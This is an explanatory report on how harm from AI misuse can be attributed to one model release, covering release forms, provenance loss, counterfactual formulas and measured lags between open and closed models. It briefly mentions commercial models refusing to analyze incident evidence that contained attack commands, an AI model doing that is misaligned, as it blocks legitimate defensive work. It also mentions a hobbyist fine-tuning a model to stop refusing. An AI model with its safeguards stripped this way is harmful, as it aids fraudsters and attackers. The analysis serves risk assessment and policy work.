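# Attributing Widespread Harm to a Single AI Model Release

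## Why harm from AI is hard to trace to one release

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who can use it. It can keep the model in-house, sell access through a website, share it with a few trusted partners, or publish it for anyone to download. If people later use models of that kind to run scams or break into computers, attribution means working out how much of the damage happened because of that one decision. The question comes up when a company weighs its next launch, a victim sues, a regulator drafts rules, or critics look back at a launch they think was reckless or a refusal to launch they think was pointless.

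Harm from an AI model is hard to trace to one release because it may appear years later, when several companies may offer equally capable models. Tracing is harder still when other people and firms stand between the developer and the person harmed, because information about the original model tends to get lost along the way.

### What a release is

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. The developer's release decision therefore covers whether to release the model, when, to whom and with what safeguards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms of release matter most for attribution.

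Under closed access, people can use the model only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chatbot or a connection for other software. In a staged release, the developer widens access over time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls the gradual rollout of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 the canonical case. Under restricted access, only people the developer has vetted can use the model. With open weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model because the developer publishes its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

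A single model can be released in several forms at once. Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names in June 2026, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The general public got Fable 5, with filters that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other topics to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity filters lifted. An earlier model of similar strength had gone to a limited group in April. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). "The release" of a model can therefore mean several decisions, and anyone attributing harm to it has to specify which one.

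The same launch showed that a developer can withdraw access to a closed model after releasing it. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later.

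A developer cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as having "no undo button." Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find the file elsewhere or may already have it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one.

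"Reversible" here means only that the developer can stop future use. Shutting down a closed model does not affect outputs people have already collected, including those a competitor has used to train an imitation (a practice called distillation). The developer would also be unable to stop future use of a closed model if its weights were stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025. Open weights differ in that the developer gives up control deliberately and permanently from the day of release.

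### Capability classes and diffuse harm

Misusers rarely need one particular model, only one that can do the job. A capability class is a group of models, from any developer, that can all do a given harmful or useful thing. (Anthropic's term "Mythos-class" is narrower and refers to a tier of its own products.) The class has to be defined by task because, as Commey points out, a model might be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out a whole intrusion unaided. Attribution depends a good deal on how broadly the class is defined. If the class is "models that write fluent English," nearly every release looks replaceable, and if it is "models with exactly this test score," none does.

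Some harms from a capability class are easy to trace. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose and the patient saves the conversation, the injury can be linked to a specific output. Diffuse harm is harder to trace because it is spread over many people, reaches them through many actors, and often becomes visible only in statistics. Suppose AI makes fraudulent messages more convincing. Each victim sees one convincing message, and some would have fallen for a cruder one. The effect of AI appears, if at all, as a rise in yearly fraud figures, which don't identify the models used.

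### From developer to victim

A hypothetical case shows where the original model's name gets lost. A developer publishes an open-weight model. A hobbyist trains it further on a small set of examples until it stops refusing requests, then uploads the result under a new name. A small software firm builds a cheap email-writing app on the renamed model. A fraudster subscribes to the app and uses it to write to pensioners, posing as their bank, and one of them transfers her savings.

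By default, a developer cannot see how its model is used after someone downloads the weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note that someone might run the weights on a personal computer, on a rented cloud server, or through a specialized model-hosting company, which might agree to help the developer. Tse and colleagues add that one stripped copy can reach a large number of users.

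When a hobbyist modifies a model and uploads it, the new version will probably have less documentation than the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzes 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing them. It finds that model cards (the documents that describe a model) get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text further down the family trees that link modified models to their parents.

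More information is lost when the software firm builds its app. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited 124,278 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. They checked whether copyright notices, which common open licenses require people to pass along, were kept at each step. Only 5.75% of the applications using a model with a complete notice kept that notice. These notices are legal paperwork, so tracking them is an imperfect proxy for knowing where a model came from. The audit also understates the problem in one respect, because the auditors could connect applications to models using public code that named the model it loaded. A customer of a commercial app usually has no code to search.

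The firm also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that shape how the model behaves. Other firms in the chain may add their own, and each sees only its own contribution. *Position is Power* (2025) connects this problem to an "accountability horizon," the limit of what any one participant can see. Firms also do not pass on what they know about risks, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives commercial confidentiality as the likely reason. It also notes that some risks arise only when separately built parts interact, so no one may have known about them.

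A pensioner harmed through an AI-written email may have only the email as evidence. Closed-model providers can mark their output so that software can recognize it later, but someone running open weights can skip or remove the marking. Researchers are working on ways to test whether one model descends from another, and on identifying patterns hidden in the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, making these techniques reliable after someone modifies the model is still an open problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing harmful models among its priorities. Even a perfect test of ancestry would require access to the suspect model, which the email does not provide.

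Harm from a closed model is easier to trace than harm from an open-weight one because every request passes through the provider, but the provider may not keep its records for long. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days and then, in almost all cases, deletes it. Those records are useful for catching an attack in progress but of little use for investigating a fraud discovered the following year.

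### The problem of many hands

For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for relationships between organizations in AI. They found about 9,700 organizations, from chipmakers to the businesses that use finished products, but their search did not capture private deals. They made the map partly because responsibility fragments when many organizations jointly produce and deploy a system.

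In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to a difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Thompson (2014) later wrote in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that "the profusion of agents obscures the location of agency." *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning, where a bias can enter with the choice of dataset and grow at each later stage of development. In a report commissioned by Mozilla, the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila applies it to the whole chain of companies behind an AI product and considers how liability law should divide the burden among them.

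AI releases add a complication that a single government office does not have. Many hands contribute to the chain between one developer and a victim, but chains starting from other developers could also have led to the same victim. The pensioner's email, for example, might have come from a different model and been just as well written.

### Three questions that people run together

"Was the developer responsible?" can mean at least three things.

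Attributing harm to a release can mean estimating how much difference the release made. The estimate compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had chosen otherwise. The result is an amount of harm, and finding it does not require judging anyone's conduct.

Attribution can mean dividing responsibility for harm that has already happened among the developer, whoever modified the model, the app builder, the fraudster and any rival developers who contributed. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, warns that showing someone to be one of many causes does not make them the most important one, still less responsible for the whole outcome.

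Attributing harm to a release can also mean asking whether the developer deserves blame or owes compensation. Blame depends on what the developer knew or should have known, and on what else it could realistically have done. According to Thompson, ignorance is no excuse if it came from negligence. When officials say "I had no choice", this is usually untrue, and they tend to mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. The same goes for a company that feels pushed by competitors. A developer can owe compensation without deserving blame, because the law sometimes makes a careful company pay.

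Different ways of attributing harm can give different answers. Suppose two developers publish equivalent models on the same day, and 100 frauds follow that either model alone would have made possible. One developer had tested its model for misuse, but the other had skipped the tests to save a week.

If only one of the two models had been released, there would still have been 100 frauds, so neither release added to the total, given the other. Both models still helped the frauds happen, and whatever responsibility developers bear, their causal roles give no reason to assign one more than the other. But the developer that skipped its tests is more to blame. A developer with no rivals for years might make an enormous difference to the amount of harm yet deserve little blame, if it took every reasonable precaution and someone misused the model in a way nobody could have foreseen.

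### "Someone else would have released it anyway"

Most arguments about attribution begin from one of two intuitions, and both have something to them.

One reason harm is hard to trace to a single release is that another developer may have been about to release the same thing, so holding back would have achieved little. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. Commey makes the more general point that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get the capability, and there are many other ways, including independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through a middleman, and a rival's release. If a substitute was weeks away, it seems wrong to hold the first developer responsible for years of harm. The idea of marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what the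 world already faces, rests on the same reasoning.

The claim is empirical, however, and it can be false, or true only for some misusers. A state agency may have several ways to get a substitute, while an opportunist with little money or skill may have almost none. In Commey's model, open release then gives the opportunist nearly the full benefit of the new capability.

Intuitively, nobody answers for the harm if every developer may say that another would have released a similar model anyway. Thompson calls this the "excuse from alternative cause" and shows that if it clears one person, it also clears each of the others who would have done the same. Expecting rivals to release also makes a release more likely, because it gives each company a reason to go first.

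The claim that someone else would have released a similar model is about how much difference the release made. The objection that nobody would then be responsible is about blame, and pointing to a rival does much less to settle that. The two positions therefore conflict less than they appear to. Developers are mistaken if they think the claim fully answers the objection, and critics are mistaken if they treat the objection as proof that the release made a large difference.

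Suppose Developer A is the first to release a model with a certain harmful capability, and Developers B and C would follow with equivalent models 4 and 10 months after A. Once any developer offers the capability, it causes 100 incidents a month. For simplicity, assume this rate is the same with one supplier as with three. Over the 36 months after A's release, there would be 3,600 incidents.

Developer A can argue that developer B was only 4 months behind. The victims can reply that B will make much the same argument about A and C. The police have 3,600 reports, but hardly any identify a model. They also can't determine how many of the reported incidents A's decision to release its model caused until someone specifies what A would have done instead.

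## Defining what would have happened without the release

Instead of publishing its model for everyone at month 0, Developer A could have waited a few months, never released it, or done something in between. "Without the release" can mean any of these, and the number of incidents attributed to A's decision depends on which alternative is assumed.

### What the developer could have done instead

Suppose A published open weights with few safeguards, and every misuser could switch to B's model the day it appeared, in month 4. The table shows how many incidents A would have prevented over the 36 months by choosing differently. The percentages in the last three rows are only illustrative.

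| What A does instead | Misuse of A's model that this stops | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Never releases | All of it | 400 |
| Releases 2 months later | All of it for 2 months | 200 |
| Releases 6 months later | All of it for 6 months | 400 |
| Admits vetted users only | 95% | 380 |
| Offers a closed model and monitors its use | 60% | 240 |
| Publishes weights with stronger safeguards | 30% | 120 |

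A prevents no more harm by waiting 6 months, or by never releasing, than by waiting 4 months, because B has supplied the misusers by then. The partial measures also stop preventing harm at month 4, when the people A turned away can go to B.

Developers that release weights later have waited very different lengths of time. Commey notes that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model in July 2026 and posted the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run K3, so many people who could download the model that day still could not run it themselves. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, combined several options for GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI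 published the weights last.

No single release option is best under all assumptions. Commey scored four options in a mathematical model, using 2,048 combinations of assumptions about misuse, defense and how fast substitutes arrive. Open weights with safeguards scored best in 43.6% of the combinations, defenders-only access followed by publication in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access scored best in 32.3% of combinations. It did best when casual misuse was heavy and capable attackers were slow to find a substitute.

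### What the release is compared with

Before a release there are no incidents to count, so companies test what a model can do and compare the result with a baseline. The marginal risk they find depends on that baseline, unlike absolute risk, which is the total risk the model poses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use, including human performance without AI, the models of some past date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

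The choice of baseline can decide whether a release is judged to have added much risk. Suppose a beginner completes 20% of the steps in a practice break-in to a computer network with only a search engine, 25% with the best AI model of 2023, 45% with developer A's previous model, 58% with a rival's current model and 60% with A's new model. A's new model then adds 40 percentage points over no AI, 35 over the best model of 2023, 15 over A's previous model and 2 over the rival's. Most safety reviewers would be alarmed by a 40-point increase but reassured by a 2-point one.

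OpenAI had to choose a baseline in August 2025, when it released the open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight than before to how much the models would add to malicious capabilities beyond existing technologies, because it could not meaningfully intervene after release. It compared gpt-oss with closed models and with open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models did about as well, and the best models on the test came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

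On this test, gpt-oss added little beyond the open models already available, but a model that scores close to experts could add a great deal for a beginner who would otherwise have no AI. The near-tie with the closed model is harder to interpret because OpenAI could monitor that model's users and cut them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the counterfactual risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as unclear.

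A no-AI baseline is useful for judging how much danger AI has added overall, but it includes in each release's effect any harm that earlier releases had already made possible. A competitor baseline avoids this, but it rises with every launch, so it can miss harm that builds up across releases. Suppose ten successive releases each raise monthly incidents by 10%. Each increase looks tolerable on its own, but together they take the rate from 100 a month to 259. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about this kind of build-up and finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that small increases in marginal risk can add up.

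A baseline that includes only what is available on launch day can also distort attribution. On the day A releases, nobody else offers the capability, so A appears to add all 100 incidents a month. When B releases 4 months later, A's model is already in the baseline, so B appears to add nothing. A therefore gets the blame for all 3,600 incidents and B for none, although their releases were only 4 months apart. Estimating counterfactual impact requires forecasting what others were about to release as well as listing what they had already released.

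### Six steps for finding marginal risk

Marginal-risk analysis of open models largely goes back to Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted methods from computer security in 2024. They proposed six steps and tried them on two kinds of misuse. One was the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources. Here the culprits are mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
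2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot using older AI techniques had produced more than 100,000 of them.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals between platforms. The software itself runs on ordinary devices and had already spread widely.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can tune open models to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the tuned model, non-experts can use it easily.
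5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Stopping the spread of the general models is not feasible, but authorities and platforms can act against models built for this purpose and against distribution of the images.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here. They concluded the opposite about automated searches for software vulnerabilities, where attackers and defenders both already had automated tools and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. That conclusion assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense, an assumption that now needs to be re-examined. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports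 that by 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, could complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. The omissions matter because a study that skips the second step can show that a chatbot writes good scam emails without showing that scammers needed a chatbot to write them. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study may still be sound, but it can't by itself show that open models raised the risk.

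The six steps do not determine whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot weigh risks against benefits and leaves out the downsides of not releasing. The 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint project of the AI safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, comes closer to a decision by sorting models into a green zone (publish the weights), a yellow zone (restrict or stage the release) and a red zone (suspend it).

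Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers test the most dangerous version a well-resourced misuser could make from it. They recommend testing again after a material change in the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. Whether a model is acceptable also depends on how well a society can absorb the harm, so an unacceptable model could become acceptable after hospitals and banks improve their defenses.

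Tse and colleagues recommend matching evaluation effort to a model's distance from the best closed models, with lighter checks for releases well below them. This recommendation deserves some caution, because a model can be well behind the closed frontier and still be the most capable one anyone can download. Such a model gives a large increase in capability to a misuser whom closed providers keep out.

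### The time-shift formula

The harm caused by A's release is the area between two curves of monthly incidents, one for the world in which A releases its model and one for the baseline world in which it does not. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same construction in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* to measure the value of changing humanity's future.

The formula is simplest when the release changes only the date on which the capability arrives. Let L be the replacement lag, the time until another developer offers an equivalent. During the first L months, the world without A's release has no incidents of this kind. After that, the two worlds have the same number each month, so the later months cancel out. What remains is the harm during the lag:

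impact = incidents between A's release and the first replacement

If incidents run at a constant rate r, the impact is r × L. In the example this is 100 × 4 = 400 incidents, or 11% of the 3,600. The other 3,200 would have happened anyway. Developer C does not affect the result, because B has already replaced A by the time C arrives. If A postpones its release by D months, this prevents r × D or r × L incidents, whichever is smaller. That is why waiting 6 months and never releasing gave the same result in the table.

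### When harm grows over time

The constant rate depends on an unstated assumption that makes a big difference once harm grows. Suppose the rate starts at zero, rises steadily to 120 incidents a month over the first year, and then stays there. The first year has 720 incidents and the next two together have 2,880, so the total is still 3,600.

Growth in incidents may start when the capability appears, because criminals need time to learn what a model can do, build tools around it and teach one another. If A withholds, they begin learning 4 months later, when B releases, and all the growth that follows is delayed by 4 months. Withholding then prevents the equivalent of 4 months at the full rate of 120 incidents a month, or 480 incidents.

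Most of that benefit comes after B's release. Withholding prevents 80 incidents before month 4. From month 4 to month 12, the rate is 40 a month lower than it would have been, which prevents 320 more. The gap closes between months 12 and 16 as the delayed curve catches up, and withholding prevents another 80 in that time.

Growth in incidents may instead depend on the date, regardless of who releases a model or when. The rate might follow how many people bank online, for example, or how cheap computing has become. In that case, when B releases at month 4, incidents jump straight to the 40 a month they would have reached with A's release. Withholding prevents only the incidents from the first 4 months, when the rate would have climbed from 0 to 40 a month. At an average of 20 a month, that is 80 incidents.

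The results differ sixfold because a delay removes time from the top of the curve in the first case and from the bottom in the second. Real harm probably grows for both kinds of reason, so the answer would lie somewhere in between. An analyst can look for evidence of each by checking whether misuse took off in each country or language a fixed time after suitable models became available there, or at about the same date everywhere.

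The effect of withholding also depends on when the harm ends. The calculations above stop at month 36 in both worlds, which makes sense if the harm ends on a fixed date, for example because a new payment system is already scheduled for that month. But banks might start work on a fix only once losses appear, and need 36 months to finish. In that case, if A withholds, the harm starts and ends 4 months later. All 3,600 incidents still happen, so withholding delays the harm without preventing any of it. Ord argues similarly in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the value of speeding up progress depends on whether the end of humanity also comes sooner.

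### People who would not switch

The time-shift formula assumes that B's model fully replaces A's, but Williams and colleagues explain why it might not. Misusers may not know that another model can help them, and may keep trying a famous model instead of a lesser-known one that would suit them better. Switching can be hard, especially from a closed service to an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful together than either is alone, in which case A's model adds harm even after B's arrives.

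Suppose 90 of every 100 monthly incidents would move to B at once, and the other 10 depend on something that only A and C offer, such as a version that runs on a laptop. Withholding A's model then prevents 400 incidents before month 4 and 10 a month for the next 6 months, for a total of 460. If C never arrived, withholding the model would prevent those 10 a month for the remaining 32 months, for a total of 720. Incomplete switching therefore adds a small number of prevented incidents each month, possibly for a long time.

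Accidental harms need a different calculation, because nobody is looking for a model that will cause them. Williams and colleagues point out that harm from bad health advice probably rises with the number of people exposed to it. If A's launch brings in people who would never have used B's model, the harm to those people counts toward A's impact, no matter how soon B releases its own.

### An uncertain lag

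Nobody knows the lag exactly, even afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened if A had held back. B's launch date may also depend on A's release. If B trained its model partly on the outputs of A's model, it would have taken longer without them, so the 4 months between the two launches understate the true lag.

With a constant rate, the average lag is enough. If the lag is equally likely to be 1 month or 7, withholding prevents either 100 incidents or 700, for an average of 400, the same as with a certain lag of 4 months. When harm grows with the calendar, the average lag gives the wrong answer. A 1-month lag then covers 5 incidents and a 7-month lag covers 245. The average is 125, although a certain lag of 4 months gives 80. The general method is to multiply each month's incidents by the chance that no substitute would have arrived by then, and add up the results. (This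 works when harm is constant or follows the calendar. If growth starts with the capability, the analyst has to calculate the impact separately for each possible lag and average the answers.)

Long lags can greatly raise the expected impact even when they are unlikely. At the constant rate, if there is a 90% chance that B would follow at month 4 and a 10% chance that nobody would release an equivalent within the 36 months, the expected impact is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 3,600 = 720 incidents. The small chance of having no rival nearly doubles the estimate, so a company that considers only the most likely date will tend to underestimate its effect.

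However, having several routes to a substitute shortens the expected wait, which Commey counts as over when the first route succeeds. If one route takes 12 months on average and another takes 6, and each has a constant chance of succeeding at any time, the average wait for the first success is 4 months.

### What defenders do with the delay

So far, the calculation has counted only the harm avoided during the delay. The delay could also reduce later harm if defenders use the time well. Suppose banks and software firms spend the 4 months preparing, and this cuts all later incidents by a quarter. Withholding the model then prevents 400 incidents in the first 4 months and 25 a month for the remaining 32 months. That adds up to 1,200 incidents, which is a third of the total instead of a ninth.

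Withholding a model does not by itself give defenders this benefit, because they can't use it either. Landolt and colleagues study the problem as a game in which a lab decides when to give a new model to software defenders and when to give it to attackers. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit. Giving both sides a better model at the same time speeds up both, but attackers still finish first.

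Defenders' advantage in the game comes from having the model while attackers are still using the previous generation. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start lasts about 168 days and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, about a fifth. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release.

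The Firefox fixes are better evidence than the 168 days. Landolt and colleagues took their success rates for attackers and defenders from a panel of five "experts", all played by the same language model. Their game also rules out attackers getting an equivalent model elsewhere during the head start, which is the possibility that a replacement lag measures.

In Commey's formula, a head start for defenders works only if they have protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If each side needs four months on average and the head start lasts four months, the chance of success is 43%. An unlimited head start raises this only to 50%, because attackers still finish first half the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start works 11% of the time.

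The value of a delay therefore differs between fields. A browser maker can ship a patch within weeks, but Anthropic worries that defending against an engineered virus would take years at best. Four months would make little difference there unless defenders used the time to start something they would otherwise have put off. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how a developer can make a delay more useful by investing in defenders while it opens access in stages.

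### Benefits forgone

Withholding a model also delays its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues list scientific research, competition and outside scrutiny among the benefits of open models. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a US government report, considers added risks and added benefits together, but calls measuring them "extremely difficult."

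Some benefits of a release are defensive. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Commey recounts that commercial models refused to analyze the evidence because it contained real attack commands, so the response team completed the analysis with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. The case shows that keeping a model from attackers can also keep it from the people investigating them, though it does not show how often this happens.

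The time-shift formula applies to benefits as well. Suppose A's model also helps small firms and hospitals block 60 attacks of an older kind each month, and B's model would do this equally well. If A withholds its model, it prevents 400 incidents and allows 240 others, a net reduction of 160. Both numbers shrink in proportion to the lag, so with a 1-month lag, withholding prevents 100 incidents and allows 60. A close rival therefore makes the release matter less, but it does not turn a harmful release into a beneficial one.

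This changes if attackers and defenders wait different lengths of time. B might sell its model only through a closed service that criminals can trick but hospitals cannot use because of rules on patient data. Criminals then wait 4 months for B's model, while hospitals and small firms wait 10 months for C to publish open weights. Withholding A's model still prevents 400 incidents but now allows 600, a net increase of 200. To find out whether withholding the model would have helped, the analyst has to estimate how long attackers and defenders would each have waited for another one.

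## Estimating how soon another developer would have offered the same capability

An analyst can measure a replacement lag after the fact by choosing a level of capability and calculating the time between the first model to reach it and the first model from another developer to do so. Most published measurements track how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Recent estimates range from about 4 to 10 months, depending on what the researchers tested and what they counted as catching up.

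The time-shift formula needs the time another developer would have taken if the first model had never come out. This equals the observed lag between the two releases only if the second developer learned nothing from the first model and felt no pressure from it.

### Starting and stopping the clock

*How far behind are open models?* uses the simplest design, covering 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). For most of them, it sets a threshold at every 5 percentage points of score and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each threshold until an open model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

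This method only works if someone has tested the relevant models. If nobody ran the benchmark on the first open model to reach a threshold, the estimated delay will be too long. The analysts had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge at each threshold whether an untested model would probably have changed the result, and they overruled it in some cases. About 110 measurements remained after this screening.

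The research organization Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model did not score significantly higher. On average, that date was four months earlier. The same method gave three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

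Epoch AI's definition of catching up is generous. It re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag grows from four months to six. In the example, those two months correspond to 200 incidents, so anyone quoting a lag should also state the definition used to measure it.

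The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's own set, which includes unpublished tests and which CAISI settled on before seeing any results, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

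CAISI borrows its scoring method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. For attribution, this comparison is often more informative than a lag in months because it gives some idea of how much less a misuser could do with the substitute.

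Private tests are the better guide to what a model can do outside a laboratory, but they can overstate how far open models lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the models' scores. Closed developers also have access to some nominally private tests. For example, OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and can see most of its problems.

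### Lags in cyber capability

A general capability index is of limited use for attributing a particular kind of harm, because developers that have caught up in one field may be far behind in another. The relevant lag is the one for the class of capabilities that causes the harm.

Cyber capability has the most measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting one vulnerability, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take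 a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The second problem might be easier for a misuser to fix, by supplying the plan. So a criminal who works alongside the model may face a lag closer to the short-task figure, while one who wants the model to do everything has to wait longer.

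Other groups have found similar lags. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, found open models 5.7 months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3, the best open model on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, scored as high as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI use different tasks, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the lag has grown since AISI's estimate in July.

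Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a model can lead in one capability and lag far behind in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) when it came out in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, found that on a simulated network K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did.

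But K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. It therefore matched the capability in July 2026 if the chosen level is finishing the attack at all, but not if it is finishing more often than not. The right level depends on the misuse. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred badly defended companies, whereas someone with a single target and one chance needs a reliable model.

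### From past lags to the next one

The measurements so far estimate how long ago the leading models reached the level of today's best open model. But a company deciding whether to release a model has to estimate when others will match it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, points out that this forward-looking gap is a forecast and depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

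Forecasting from past lags can make the wait look too short, because the data leave out capability levels that no other developer has reached yet. Suppose closed models have crossed ten thresholds. Open models matched six of them after an average of 4 months, but still haven't matched the other four after 9 months. The average lag for all ten must be at least 6 months, even if open models match the remaining four tomorrow.

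The omission matters most after an unusually large advance. AISI warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict how soon open models will match the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. An estimate of GPT-4's impact based on a typical lag would have been badly wrong.

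Analysts can also go wrong by forecasting one capability and checking the forecast against another. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) sets this estimate beside the release ten weeks later of a Chinese model that rivals the American leaders on key benchmarks. The model, Kimi K3, was still well behind in cyber capabilities. Its coding scores therefore do not refute Amodei's estimate, though they are a good reason not to assume that a lead in any one field will last.

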